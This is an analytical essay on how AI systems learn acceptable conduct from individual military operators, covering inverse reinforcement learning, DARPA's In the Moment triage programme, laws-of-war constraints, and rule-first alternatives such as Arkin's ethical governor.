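# Learning values from individual operators whose ethics vary widely

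## How an AI can learn acceptable conduct from its operator

Value learning is a family of methods for building AI systems that infer acceptable conduct from people's choices, answers or instructions. In the older approach, programmers write the conduct down as rules, but nobody can list the right act for every situation in advance. Some value-learning systems learn from large groups of people, and others from a single operator, the person who uses and directs the AI in its work, such as a soldier, an officer or a medic.

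However, two experienced leaders facing the same battlefield scenario may decide differently, as the US military's research agency, DARPA (2022), observed when it announced a programme on such systems. If each leader trains a copy of the same machine, the two copies can treat civilians differently, even though both leaders are competent and neither has broken a law.

### Three ways to learn from one person

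The most direct method is to copy the operator. Engineers record the situations an operator faced and what the operator did, then train the AI to predict the operator's choices. The AI does not learn why the operator made those choices, so it is least reliable in new situations. *AI Ethics* (2017), an introductory essay on machine morality, gives two reasons to go beyond copying: the learner will not see a demonstration for every situation, and it may be unable to do what the demonstrator did, for example if it has wheels and the demonstrator has legs.

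Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the trade-offs behind an operator's choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that attaches a number to each thing that can happen, and the software finds the behaviour that earns the highest total over time. The inverse method infers the reward function from behaviour. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) define the problem formally in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*. The learner has a list of possible states of the world, a list of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a starting state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. It also has records of what a demonstrator did. Its task is to find a reward function under which the recorded behaviour is close to the best available. Ordinary reinforcement learning can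 then use that function to choose actions, including in situations the operator never met.

More recent systems measure the operator first and steer a general-purpose language model afterwards. What they measure are decision-making attributes. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines a key attribute as something other than competence and expertise that shapes an expert's decision in a difficult case or an ethical dilemma. Values qualify, and so does the amount of information an expert wants before deciding. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, work with four attributes that matter in triage, the sorting of casualties by who gets treated first:

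- merit focus, the extent to which someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation;
- affiliation focus, the extent to which someone ranks them by closeness to their own military unit;
- personal safety, the extent to which someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous;
- search or stay, the extent to which someone goes looking for more casualties at the expense of those already in hand.

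Researchers measure each attribute with probes, short scenarios that force a choice. These measurements form the operator profile, and the aim is for the AI to decide as that particular expert would.

An operator can steer a model with a written instruction. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), researchers who wanted a model to act with high fairness prompted it for both high and low fairness, then counted the high-fairness answers as votes for an option and the low-fairness answers as votes against it. *ALIGN* (2025) includes an example in which a thief and the person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. The baseline AI, which has no profile, treats the thief first, citing the severity of the wounds. With the target set to high "moral desert", the system treats the other person first, citing greater moral merit. This single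 demonstration shows that an instruction can reverse a life-or-death choice, but not how reliably it does so.

### The choice model

To infer trade-offs from choices, a learner needs some assumption about how the one produces the other. A common assumption is that people mostly pick the option they value most, and depart from it more often when the options are close. For an operator in situation *s*, the probability of choosing option *a* is then:

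$$P(a \mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\sum_k w_k f_k(a,s)\right)}{\sum_{b}\exp\left(\beta\sum_k w_k f_k(b,s)\right)}$$

Each *f* is a feature of the option, such as the number of civilians it is likely to hurt, and each *w* is the weight the operator gives that feature. The weighted sum is the option's value to the operator. The denominator adds up the numerator's expression for every option *b* on the list. β measures how consistently the operator chooses. When β is zero, the operator chooses at random, and as it grows, the operator almost always chooses the option with the highest value. Given the features and the operator's choices, the learner searches for the weights that make those choices most probable.

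This is usually called Boltzmann rationality, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as a form of noisy optimality. When one decision leads to another, an option's value also includes the later rewards it makes possible.

In a hypothetical case, a squad is under fire from a house and can legally either clear it on foot, with one soldier expected to be wounded, or call in mortars, with three villagers expected to be wounded. An operator who assigns −1 to each wounded person, soldier or villager, values the first option at −1 and the second at −3. With β set to 1, the formula predicts that this operator will go in on foot about 88% of the time. An operator who assigns −1 to a wounded soldier but only −0.2 to a wounded villager values the mortars at −0.6 and will go in on foot about 40% of the time. Machines that learn from these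 two operators will differ in the same way.

A learner can infer very little from one kind of scenario, though. Weights of −4 for a soldier and −2 for a villager also produce 88 in 100, and that operator thinks a soldier matters twice as much as a villager. With one villager instead of three, the even-handed operator goes in on foot half the time, and the other does so about 12 times in 100. To estimate an operator's weights reliably, a learner needs choices across many different mixtures of harm.

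### What the model takes for granted

People may not make choices by adding up weighted considerations. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), which deals with choices between pairs of kidney patients, includes simulated decision-makers who use shortcuts. One counts how many features favour each patient, takes the patient with the higher count, and picks at random if the counts are equal. Another applies a threshold to the number of dependents and uses other features mainly to break ties. No fixed weight per villager could describe a soldier who only counted considerations, because that soldier would notice that the mortars hurt more villagers than the assault does, but would choose the same way whether the difference was one villager or thirty.

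A learner that is wrong about how people choose can badly misjudge what they value. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner that treated everybody as Boltzmann-rational, meaning noisily optimal, did far worse than one that knew the true kind of irrationality. One simulated walker could see only a few steps ahead, so it went for the reward within view and missed another further off. The learner that assumes noisy optimality takes this as evidence that the distant reward was not much better. It would likewise mistake an exhausted sergeant who cannot think past the next ten minutes for one who doesn't care what happens to the village afterwards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show mathematically that very mild errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can lead to very large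 errors in the inferred reward, though they do not establish how often this happens.

Choices also mix values with beliefs. Two operators may disagree about the house because one expects villagers inside and the other expects none. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) separates the two in emergency triage by asking language models in one query how likely a patient was to need emergency care and in another what to recommend. Seven of its eight prompting regimes also included a plain-language statement of how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary referral. With a human operator, researchers can partly separate values from beliefs by fixing the facts in a probe, which is a good reason to prefer probes to field records.

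Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, but many duties depend on earlier events. Kasenberg and colleagues simulated a robot that must care for a patient if and only if the patient's latest signal gave consent. The patient signalled only occasionally, and the state did not record the last signal. In each of 500 trials, the method learned conduct that was wrong at 30 to 70 per cent of time steps. Adding the last signal to the state would fix this case, as they acknowledge, but designers would have to know beforehand which part of the past matters, which is close to knowing the norm already. They prefer to infer the norm itself, as a statement in a formal language with terms for "until" and "from now on", which a person can read and correct. The search for such statements is slow. Still, the problem is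 serious for soldiers, because an enemy who laid down a weapon a minute ago has a protection that the same person lacked before.

The method depends most on the assumption that an operator's conduct shows what the operator thinks is right. People don't always do what is right, as *AI Ethics* points out, and often they know it at the time. Soldiers act out of fear or anger, and they follow orders they dislike. A lieutenant who holds fire only because orders require it leaves the same record as one who holds fire out of concern for the villagers, so the formula assigns both the same weights. Probes remove the fear and the orders, but they record what people choose in a quiet room rather than in the field. Even a perfect estimate of an operator's moral views would not be evidence that those views are correct.

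### Where the law leaves a choice and where it leaves none

Soldiers already have rules about whom they may attack. A noncombatant is a person who takes no direct part in fighting and whom no one may target; in surveys of troops, the word mainly means local civilians. The principle of distinction requires forces to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict*, the opening chapter of the 2019 US Army and Marine Corps manual, also prohibits attacks on enemies who are out of the fight because of wounds or capture.

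Proportionality covers civilian harm that an attacker foresees but does not intend. *The Principle of Proportionality*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the treaty's wording, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its troops may use force. They can add restrictions beyond those in the law, and American troops must obey both the law and the rules.

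The term "excessive" has no numerical threshold. After NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, a committee working for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, listed the questions that proportionality leaves unresolved. They included how to value military advantage relative to injury to noncombatants, and how far a commander must expose his own forces to spare civilians, which is the choice at the house. The committee wrote that the answers "may differ depending on the background and values of the decision maker", and doubted that a human rights lawyer would weigh the two sides as an experienced combat commander does. It proposed the judgment of the "reasonable military commander" as the standard. The committee expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that an attack was clearly disproportionate, so the standard rules out a good deal,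 but it allows more than one answer in close cases.

In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how far experts agree by putting two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the experts did not agree on how many civilian casualties would be excessive, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer than American officers did. Two scenarios are a narrow base, but the disagreement among the people best placed to judge bears directly on the weight of a civilian casualty, which the choice model needs.

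Law and doctrine leave several acceptable answers to these discretionary choices, but they prohibit torture outright. The ICRC's *Torture and ill treatment* describes the ban as absolute and rules out every justification, including security. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets the minimum standard for treating people in any armed conflict, forbids torture "at any time and in any place whatsoever", along with hostage-taking and the murder of people who take no active part in the fighting. Military necessity is no excuse either, because, as *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict* explains, states already had the pressures of war in mind when they wrote these rules.

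The choice model cannot represent such a ban. An exponential is never zero, so every option on the list keeps some probability, and however large the weight against torture, a large enough benefit will outweigh it. In this model, an operator who would torture a prisoner to save a comrade differs from one who would refuse only in having a smaller weight against torture, which the learner would estimate like any other. To prohibit an option, a designer has to remove it from the list before applying the formula.

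The attribute "search or stay" looks like a matter for a medic's judgment. Affiliation focus is harder to classify, because Common Article 3 requires care for the wounded and humane treatment "without any adverse distinction" on grounds such as race, religion or wealth. A medic with a strong enough preference for their own unit could leave an enemy casualty without care.

### Whose values

There are four answers to whose values should settle the choices that remain open. The first is the operator's, based on DARPA's hypothesis that people will more readily delegate hard decisions to an AI matched to them. The second is the institution's. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, takes this approach by extending to machines the frameworks the US military already uses to govern the ethical conduct of its people. The third is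 to pool many people's judgments into one standard, by averaging or voting, so that no single operator's outlook decides. The fourth is to have a person make every moral judgment while the AI supplies facts and forecasts.

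## The case for matching the AI to its individual operator

The most developed attempt to fit an AI to one person's values is In the Moment, a research programme that DARPA announced in March 2022. It deals with decisions that people must make quickly and with too few supplies, where trusted experts often disagree and there is no agreed right answer. DARPA chose battlefield triage as the first test.

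### Why follow the operator

Developers normally test an AI against an answer key, such as a set of photographs that people have already labelled, but hard triage decisions have no such key. In its 2022 call for research proposals for *In the Moment*, DARPA argued that nobody could defend fielding an AI without rigorous tests, and that trust in these systems therefore needs another basis. It proposed to measure how closely the AI's way of deciding resembles that of people whom the military already trusts with such decisions.

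The idea came from medical imaging, where radiologists may disagree about where an organ or a diseased area ends. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes how engineers compare the software's outline with those drawn by many experts, and rate the software as comparable to a human if its outline falls within their spread. This test is sensible, but many different AIs could stay within the range of expert opinion, and the analogy doesn't give the programme the reason it needs to prefer the one that matches a particular expert.

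The argument for matching an AI to one expert comes from delegation. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to hand difficult decisions to an algorithm. DARPA's best example is the commander of a combat support hospital, a colonel trained as a trauma surgeon. This commander would probably have to answer for every medical decision in the hospital, including those of an autonomous system. Suppose the colonel thinks it wrong to abandon a dying patient to save two others, and the machine does exactly that. The colonel would then be responsible for an act they would have refused to perform. The argument assumes only that people should not have to answer for choices they reject, so it does not depend on the colonel's values being correct.

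The case for matching the individual is also limited mainly to experts with authority over the decision. DARPA's other example is a small unit whose members have little medical training. There the AI would model a group of experienced triage experts, perhaps three to five people, who need not agree with each other. It would follow those experts' priorities instead of those of the soldier using it.

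DARPA also argues that an AI with fixed values would not suit the military. The developers of a self-driving car can decide in advance how much risk it should take, because traffic rules rarely change. Rules of engagement and a commander's intentions, however, can change within a single operation. This is a good reason to build an AI whose priorities someone can reset. But most operators receive both the rules and the intentions from their superiors, so the argument does not show that the AI's priorities should come from the operator's personal ethics.

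Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, see an urgent need for AI that can act without human supervision when a decision must be made within seconds, while still matching trusted decision-makers. Their example of a hard case is the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, after which one hospital received more than 200 people with penetrating gunshot wounds. A small team of doctors and nurses sorted them over several hours, with minimal resources and no good guidance for such an event. The case shows why experts might reasonably disagree, but it is weaker evidence for taking people out of the decision, since the staff had hours rather than seconds and did the sorting themselves.

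### From answers to an operator profile

Researchers first have to decide which attributes to measure, and the programme's list has changed several times. The dataset in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* uses six attributes drawn from earlier psychological research and interviews with triage experts. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, started with three others: willingness to deny or withdraw care, concern for patients' later quality of life, and priority for the mission. Their main experiments used quality of life and "volume of life", which is how strongly a medic tries to save as many people as possible. The four attributes that McVay and colleagues use (merit focus, affiliation focus, personal safety, and search or stay) came later. DARPA told applicants in 2025 that it had no standard set and was looking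 for attributes that hold across domains and predict trust.

In each probe, Cohn's team showed participants two casualties on a computer screen and offered five courses of action, under time pressure. Participants who scored high on volume of life favoured casualties with good chances of survival, while low scorers favoured the most critical one. In an early experiment, participants often could not see the trade-off clearly enough to apply their own priorities, so the researchers added a standard injury-severity score, which made the stakes clearer without recommending a choice.

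Each answer receives a score on the attribute, say from 0 to 1. The researchers then turn one person's scores into a probability distribution by kernel density estimation. They place a small smooth hump over each score and average the humps, which gives a curve that is high where the person's answers cluster and low where there are few. In symbols:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

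*n* is the number of answers, *x*ᵢ is the score of answer *i*, *K* is the shape of the hump, and *h* sets its width. The height of the curve at *x* shows how concentrated the person's answers are around that score.

A curve keeps information that an average loses. A medic who scores 0.5 on every probe and a medic who alternates between 0 and 1 have the same average, even though they behave differently. Curves also spread out the alignment scores. When Cohn and colleagues used one number per attribute as the target, the scores bunched between about 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for AI decisions that they had designed to match perfectly.

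The weak point is that each profile rests on too few answers. Cohn's team estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario. In one experiment they used about 12 per attribute and judged that too few for a detailed curve. In the next they used six per scenario, with a new way of building distributions from sparse data. Smoothing cannot replace the missing answers, and with six points the shape of the curve depends heavily on the hump width the analyst picks.

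They later addressed this problem by calibrating on a larger group of people, who answered both simple trade-off questions and realistic scenarios. The researchers used these responses to work out how likely someone with a given level of an attribute was to give each answer. They could then infer a new participant's level from a handful of responses, without relying on an expert's view of what each response reveals. This makes better use of scarce data, as long as the calibration group resembles the operators.

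### Setting the AI to the profile

Two contractors built the AI systems. The case-based system from Parallax Advanced Research stores earlier triage decisions, indexed by the patients' injuries and the decision-maker's profile. Given a new casualty, it finds a similar case from a similar decision-maker and adapts that decision.

The other contractor, the software company Kitware, uses a language model as a judge. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the model only rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute. A simple calculation then chooses the patient by finding the option closest to the operator's profile. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes this version, in which the profile is a list of values between 0 and 1 rather than a set of curves. The model's ratings do not depend on the operator, so engineers can compute them once and serve a new operator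 by changing only the target values.

In a hypothetical case, a roadside bomb wounds two soldiers. One is from the medic's platoon and has a leg wound that a bandage will hold for a while. The other is from an allied country's contingent and is struggling to breathe. The language model rates "treat the platoon member first" at 0.9 for affiliation focus and "treat the allied soldier first" at 0.1. The AI picks the option whose rating is closer to the operator's own affiliation focus. For an operator at 0.8, the distances are 0.1 and 0.7, so the AI sends help to the platoon member first. For an operator at 0.2, the distances swap and the allied soldier is treated first.

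Merit focus works the same way. Suppose a soldier plays with a grenade against orders and it goes off, wounding him badly and a passing clerk less badly. In the model, "treat the clerk first" scores 0.9 for merit focus and "treat the soldier first" scores 0.1. An AI matched to an operator at 0.7 treats the clerk first, because the clerk did nothing to cause the accident, while an AI matched to an operator at 0.3 treats the soldier first, because his wounds are worse.

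The injuries are not part of these calculations. They would matter only if medical need were one of the attributes or if another part of the system accounted for it. The choice also flips at 0.5 in both cases, so two operators at 0.49 and 0.51 would get opposite decisions, even though six probes are too few to distinguish them.

### Scoring the match

To see how well the AI matches an operator, researchers put the same probes to both and compare the two distributions of answers. Cohn's team used Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The calculation averages the two distributions, measures how far each lies from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. For an operator's distribution *P* and an AI's distribution *Q*:

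$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\frac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a score that increases as the distributions become more similar.

Suppose an operator faces a long series of probes, each a choice between saving the larger number and treating the worst wounded, and chooses the larger number 80% of the time. The table compares four possible AIs. The last column assumes that the AI and the operator depart from their usual choices independently.

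| How often the AI saves the larger number | Divergence from the operator | How often both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 50% |
| 100% | 0.11 | 80% |
| 20% | 0.28 | 32% |

The AI that always saves the larger number agrees with the operator more often than any of the other AIs, but its divergence is worse than that of an AI that tosses a coin. Divergence measures how far an AI's overall habits differ from the operator's, not whether the two made the same choice in the same case. An AI with a perfect score could still disagree with the operator about which patient to treat first in about a third of the cases.

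This matters for the hospital commander, who would have to answer for particular patients. If responsibility is the reason for matching the AI to its operator, the test should also count how often the two agree on individual cases, especially those the operator would find hardest to excuse.

### Fitting the person and the setting

McVay and colleagues contrast the programme with traditional alignment, which they describe as mostly universal and static, giving everyone the same fixed standard. They want alignment to be dynamic, pluralistic and specific to the context. An operator would answer questions before a deployment, and the AI would take on that operator's profile until a new operator replaced it with their own.

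Changes in context are harder to handle than a change of operator. DARPA's solicitation required the AI to show the operator's attributes in the same circumstances as the operator does, since those attributes may vary between scenarios. Cohn and colleagues give the example of a medic who begins with the patients most likely to survive and turns to the critical ones once enough lives are safe. They hold that the medic is acting on the same underlying value throughout. They may well be right, but researchers have to state beforehand which circumstances should change a person's choices, or they could explain away any mismatch as an effect of context.

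DARPA originally planned a 24-month phase in which teams would match AI systems to a group of experts in small-unit triage, then an 18-month phase in which they would match them to one individual in mass-casualty triage. The second phase began in April 2025 and, according to Kitware, extended the work to cybersecurity. Defenders of a computer network have to balance confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data unaltered) and availability (keeping systems running). If an intruder gets into a military hospital's records, shutting down the server protects the patients' privacy but leaves the surgeons without their files. Competent defenders could disagree about whether privacy or access to the files matters more.

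*ALIGN*, a 2025 Kitware paper that tests its system on medical triage, leaves open whether its attributes apply in other domains. Risk aversion could plausibly affect both a medic and a network defender, but affiliation focus has no obvious counterpart in a decision about a server. To handle several attributes at once, Kitware's newer system predicts which ones are relevant to a decision before weighing them, so an operator's attitude to personal danger need not influence a choice that puts nobody in danger.

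The second phase also aims to let the AI decide and act without anyone approving or supervising its decisions. From the start, DARPA's 2022 solicitation excluded designs that needed a person to make the difficult decisions during use. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek, then the programme's manager, expected the work to support both full automation and systems that humans could override. DARPA's *In the Moment* programme page now describes the subject as the alignment of "super intelligence" to individual humans. Without supervision, the operator's profile has to be much more accurate, because the operator will not be there to notice if the AI misreads them.

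DARPA based its targets on which decision-maker triage professionals would delegate to after comparing decisions without knowing who or what had made them. The goal was for them to prefer the matched AI over the baseline AI 60% of the time in the first phase and 85% in the second, though another passage of the solicitation gives 80%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same target as the proportion of human decisions that people delegate to AI. That is a different quantity, because a medic could prefer the matched AI in every comparison and still want to make all the decisions personally.

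### The duty to treat by medical need

Some of these attributes may conflict with a medic's legal duties. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, provides that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". Like Common Article 3, it also forbids adverse distinctions, and its listed grounds include nationality and political opinion. In the roadside case, the operator with high affiliation focus treats a soldier with a stable leg wound before one who can hardly breathe, solely because of their units. Unit membership is not a medical reason, and neither is blame for a grenade accident. Setting the order of treatment on either basis breaks the rule, even if the operator sincerely believes it is right.

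DARPA's description of these as decisions without a right answer therefore does not fit every probe. Experts may disagree about whom to treat first when the medical facts leave the matter open. But if they disagree because some of them favour their own unit over a patient in greater need, the law has already settled the question. The programme cannot separate these two kinds of disagreement by selecting attributes that predict trust. An unlawful preference might predict trust very well, since medics who favour their own unit may be happy to delegate to an AI that does the same.

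The scoring has a similar problem. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* defines a lack of fairness as, among other things, favouring one's own group. When researchers set the target to low fairness, an answer that favours the group counts as correct. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can follow a profile, but it would be a poor standard for a system in use.

Matching an AI to a biased medic could add harm, though a defender could argue that the medic would make the same choice by hand. A medic working by hand sees the patient and may reconsider, and colleagues may object. If a hospital measures the bias, stores it as a setting and runs the AI unsupervised, it has knowingly built an unlawful preference into its own equipment.

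The programme has a partial answer. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that personalisation can amplify an operator's biases. In their example, an operator has a strong concern for quality of life, and the AI gives patients with severe disabilities lower priority. They conclude that "personalization must be bounded by doctrinal or ethical baselines", but they do not specify which rules would form the baseline or how the software would enforce them, and they do not discuss Article 12. In its solicitation, DARPA assigned a separate team to advise on law, ethics and policy and to draft a certification model, and listed military policy and rules of engagement among the documents the AI could draw on. However, DARPA asked for algorithms that balance the facts of the situation against the operator's attributes, and such balancing, like the weights in the choice model, cannot guarantee that the AI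 will obey a ban.

A firmer version would treat the treatment rule like the ban on torture, dropping every option that puts a patient with less urgent needs ahead of one with more urgent needs for a non-medical reason. The AI would use the operator's profile only to choose among the remaining options. Search or stay would keep most of its importance, because medics can disagree about it on medical grounds. Affiliation focus and merit focus could at most break ties between patients with equally urgent needs, and the ban on adverse distinctions may rule out some uses of affiliation even then.

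## The case for law and institutional rules over operators' views

Every medic has a duty to treat the most urgent patient first, whatever their personal beliefs. The institutional view extends that principle to everything a military machine does. An armed force writes one standard based on the law and its own rules, installs it in every copy of the machine, and keeps it when the operator changes.

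The main argument for having a military machine follow law and institutional rules rather than its operator's views is fairness to the people its actions affect. A villager has the same legal protection whichever lieutenant is on duty, and it would be hard to explain to that villager why the machine became less careful when the shift changed. Armed forces already work hard to make conduct depend less on the individual, through training, orders and courts martial, and a machine that learned each operator's outlook would undo some of that work. A single standard is also easier to test, because a force can test it thoroughly before the machine enters service, whereas each new operator profile produces an untested version.

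### What a learner misses when it only watches

*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) argues that observed behaviour is not enough to teach a machine norms. The paper responds to a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others to give machines human values through inverse reinforcement learning.

In their example, a software agent in a shop has $50. A trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the agent, which can buy it or steal it and risk a penalty of 100 if caught. Buying leaves the agent 30 ahead. Stealing leaves it 60 ahead, minus 100 times the chance of getting caught, so stealing yields more on average whenever that chance is below 30%. Below that threshold, an agent that maximises its reward will learn to steal, and so will a second agent that infers its goals by watching the first.

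The second agent correctly infers what the first, a shoplifter, wants, and then adopts the same goal. Arnold and colleagues accept that any method that learns morals by observation would have this problem. A machine that watched a unit rough up its detainees would adopt the unit's goals in the same way.

Observing well-behaved people also gives a learner incomplete information about norms. Someone who respects a prohibition never performs the forbidden act, so a record of their behavior doesn't show what would be wrong with it. Arnold and colleagues argue that norms exist partly so that nobody needs to try stabbing a person to learn that it is wrong. The record also leaves out people's reasons. If one carer calls a nurse for a patient in pain and another sits down and holds the patient's hand, a learner that tracks only actions records a disagreement, although both carers are following the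 same norm.

This argument establishes that someone other than the demonstrator has to decide which learned patterns count as norms, but it doesn't prove that behaviour can't teach norms at all. Arnold and colleagues themselves suggest that software could search for a logical rule that fits what people do. Kasenberg and colleagues later did this by looking for short rules that a demonstrator's conduct satisfies much better than random conduct would. If a learner of that kind watched shoplifters, it might well infer a rule about leaving without paying, and a person would have to remove it.

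Arnold and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid. Engineers write each norm as a conditional statement that makes some action or state of affairs obligatory, permitted or forbidden under a given condition. Learned preferences then rank only the actions that satisfy the norms as fully as possible. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of nine squares, two of which are goals. An ordinary learner heads for the goal that is easier to reach, but once a norm forbids that square, the learner goes to the other goal.

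The qualifier "as fully as possible" is needed because norms can conflict. A duty to put out a fire may conflict with a drought ban on using water, leaving the machine to choose the lesser violation. Pure prohibitions are easier to handle because a machine that can always do nothing can obey them all at once.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed a weapon control system on similar lines and described it in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Systems*. He named it the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and it blocks the attack unless the proposal passes a series of checks:

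1. A human has authorised lethal force for the mission and accepted responsibility for it, and the system has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. No prohibition in the laws of war or the rules of engagement applies. A single match stops the attack.
3. The mission's orders require the attack. If the law would allow it but no order calls for it, the weapon stays silent.
4. Some combination of weapon and release point achieves the military aim without excessive civilian harm. The governor searches for the one that does the least.

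Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe a case in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A drone may attack enemy vehicles only inside certain kill zones. It finds a convoy in one of these zones, with a regional hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The convoy is a lawful target in a permitted place, so the decision depends on whether some weapon and release point can destroy it without excessive harm to the people in and around those buildings.

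These checks exclude the operator's attitude to civilians, but they still depend on the attitudes of the people who set the governor's thresholds. They must choose one number for "enough certainty" and another for "excessive", and the ICTY committee found that the law supplies no formula for the second. Perhaps years earlier and far from the hospital, they make the judgment that a commander would have made on the spot. The machine then applies their numbers consistently, but the numbers may still be wrong.

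In newer, DARPA-funded work, Arkin and colleagues are developing a score for how ready an autonomous weapon is for a given mission. A number represents legal compliance. A 0 means the use would be illegal, a 1 means it meets the minimum a military lawyer would accept, and higher numbers mark improvements on that minimum. An optional letter represents ethical abilities beyond the law. An A, for instance, marks the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires soldiers to actively try to reduce civilian deaths and to accept the sacrifices this involves. Because the letter is optional, a weapon can score well on legal compliance without it. The scheme also counts the commander's intent among the values a weapon should serve, so even this institutional standard depends partly on who is in command.

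### From "Innere Führung" to a testable requirement

The German project GhostPlay began with the leadership philosophy of the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, which is much vaguer than the rules that make up the laws of war. This philosophy, "Innere Führung" (roughly "inner leadership"), treats soldiers as citizens in uniform who remain committed to the constitution in war as well as in peace. For *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"*, Hofstetter and Verbovszky (2023) interviewed ten officers about it and showed how engineers could turn the answers into software requirements. They used IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from an international engineers' association for addressing ethical concerns during design.

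The example is the Gepard, an anti-aircraft tank that normally has a crew of three, rebuilt to operate with nobody inside. A specialist in ethics, the "value lead", runs the process and is supposed to keep personal opinions out of it. The value lead first defines what the system includes and where it will operate. A demonstration model might concern only auditors and researchers, while a Gepard in combat affects soldiers, civilians and opposing governments.

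Representatives of these groups then examine the design's consequences, the duties it might breach, and its effect on its users' character. They might ask whether killing from a distance would make operators careless. The value lead sorts the answers under core values such as human dignity. If one participant insists that the tank must never fire without permission, "human authorisation of fire" becomes one of the qualities that make up dignity.

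Engineers cannot build a quality, so the next step is to turn it into testable functions. The Gepard could display the probability that its target is a legitimate adversary, 98.9% in the study's example. It could also count down the seconds left for a useful shot and wait for a human to press a button. Finally, the value lead asks what could defeat each function and adds safeguards, such as testing the countdown on data the developers did not use to build it.

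This clearly links a word in a moral code to a button on a screen, which is a real improvement on a list of good intentions. Hofstetter and Verbovszky go further and claim that the ethics of an AI become measurable. Testers can measure whether the countdown is accurate, but not whether a countdown is what human dignity requires. The displayed probability also doesn't settle when to fire. If 98.9% is accurate, about one target in ninety with that reading is not a legitimate adversary. One operator might press the button at 95% and another wait for 99.5%, and both would be using the system as designed.

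The process also makes it less clear whose standard this is, because the result is a compromise between officers, a specialist and a company. The officers' ideas of "Innere Führung" varied so much that Hofstetter and Verbovszky call them a colourful bouquet, and one general expected some people to define ethical as "when we win and the others lose". Ten interviews are too few to show how common any view is in the Bundeswehr. Hofstetter co-founded the company behind the interviews and was also GhostPlay's value lead. The manufacturer's economic interests also count in ranking the values.

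"Innere Führung" allows for individual judgment, since it forbids soldiers to follow orders that violate the constitution or their own conscience. Some of the officers wanted the same freedom with AI, and one thought military leaders should decide for themselves whether to use it. A machine that imposed one standard on everybody would therefore fit badly with the code it was meant to carry out.

### Rules first, then the operator's profile

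The obvious compromise extends the fix for triage to every rule: the institution excludes options, and the operator's profile ranks the rest. In the choice model, *L(s)*, the options in situation *s* that break no rule, replaces the full list:

$$P(a \mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\sum_k w_k f_k(a,s)\right)}{\sum_{b\in L(s)}\exp\left(\beta\sum_k w_k f_k(b,s)\right)}\quad\text{if } a\in L(s),\qquad P(a \mid s)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

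Suppose a patrol holds a prisoner who may know where a bomb lies on the road ahead. The patrol can torture the prisoner, stop and search the road, or drive on. Two operators assign −1 to each soldier they expect to lose. They expect to lose no soldiers if they torture the prisoner, one if they search, and four if they drive on, though they may be wrong to think torture would work. They differ only over torture itself, which one values at −0.5 and the other at −10.

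With β at 1 and no rules, a machine that learned from the first operator tortures the prisoner 61% of the time, while one that learned from the second does so about 0.01% of the time. Once the rule removes torture from the list, both machines search the road 95% of the time and drive on otherwise. Some soldiers approve of torture in surveys, but with the rule in place, it no longer matters how many do.

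The rule works only if the software can recognise torture. An option might be listed as "keep the prisoner awake until he talks", or as "hand him to the allied unit" when that unit is known to torture prisoners. The profile makes this problem worse, because an operator who cares little about prisoners will tend to rank the harshest remaining options highly, including any torture the rule-writers missed.

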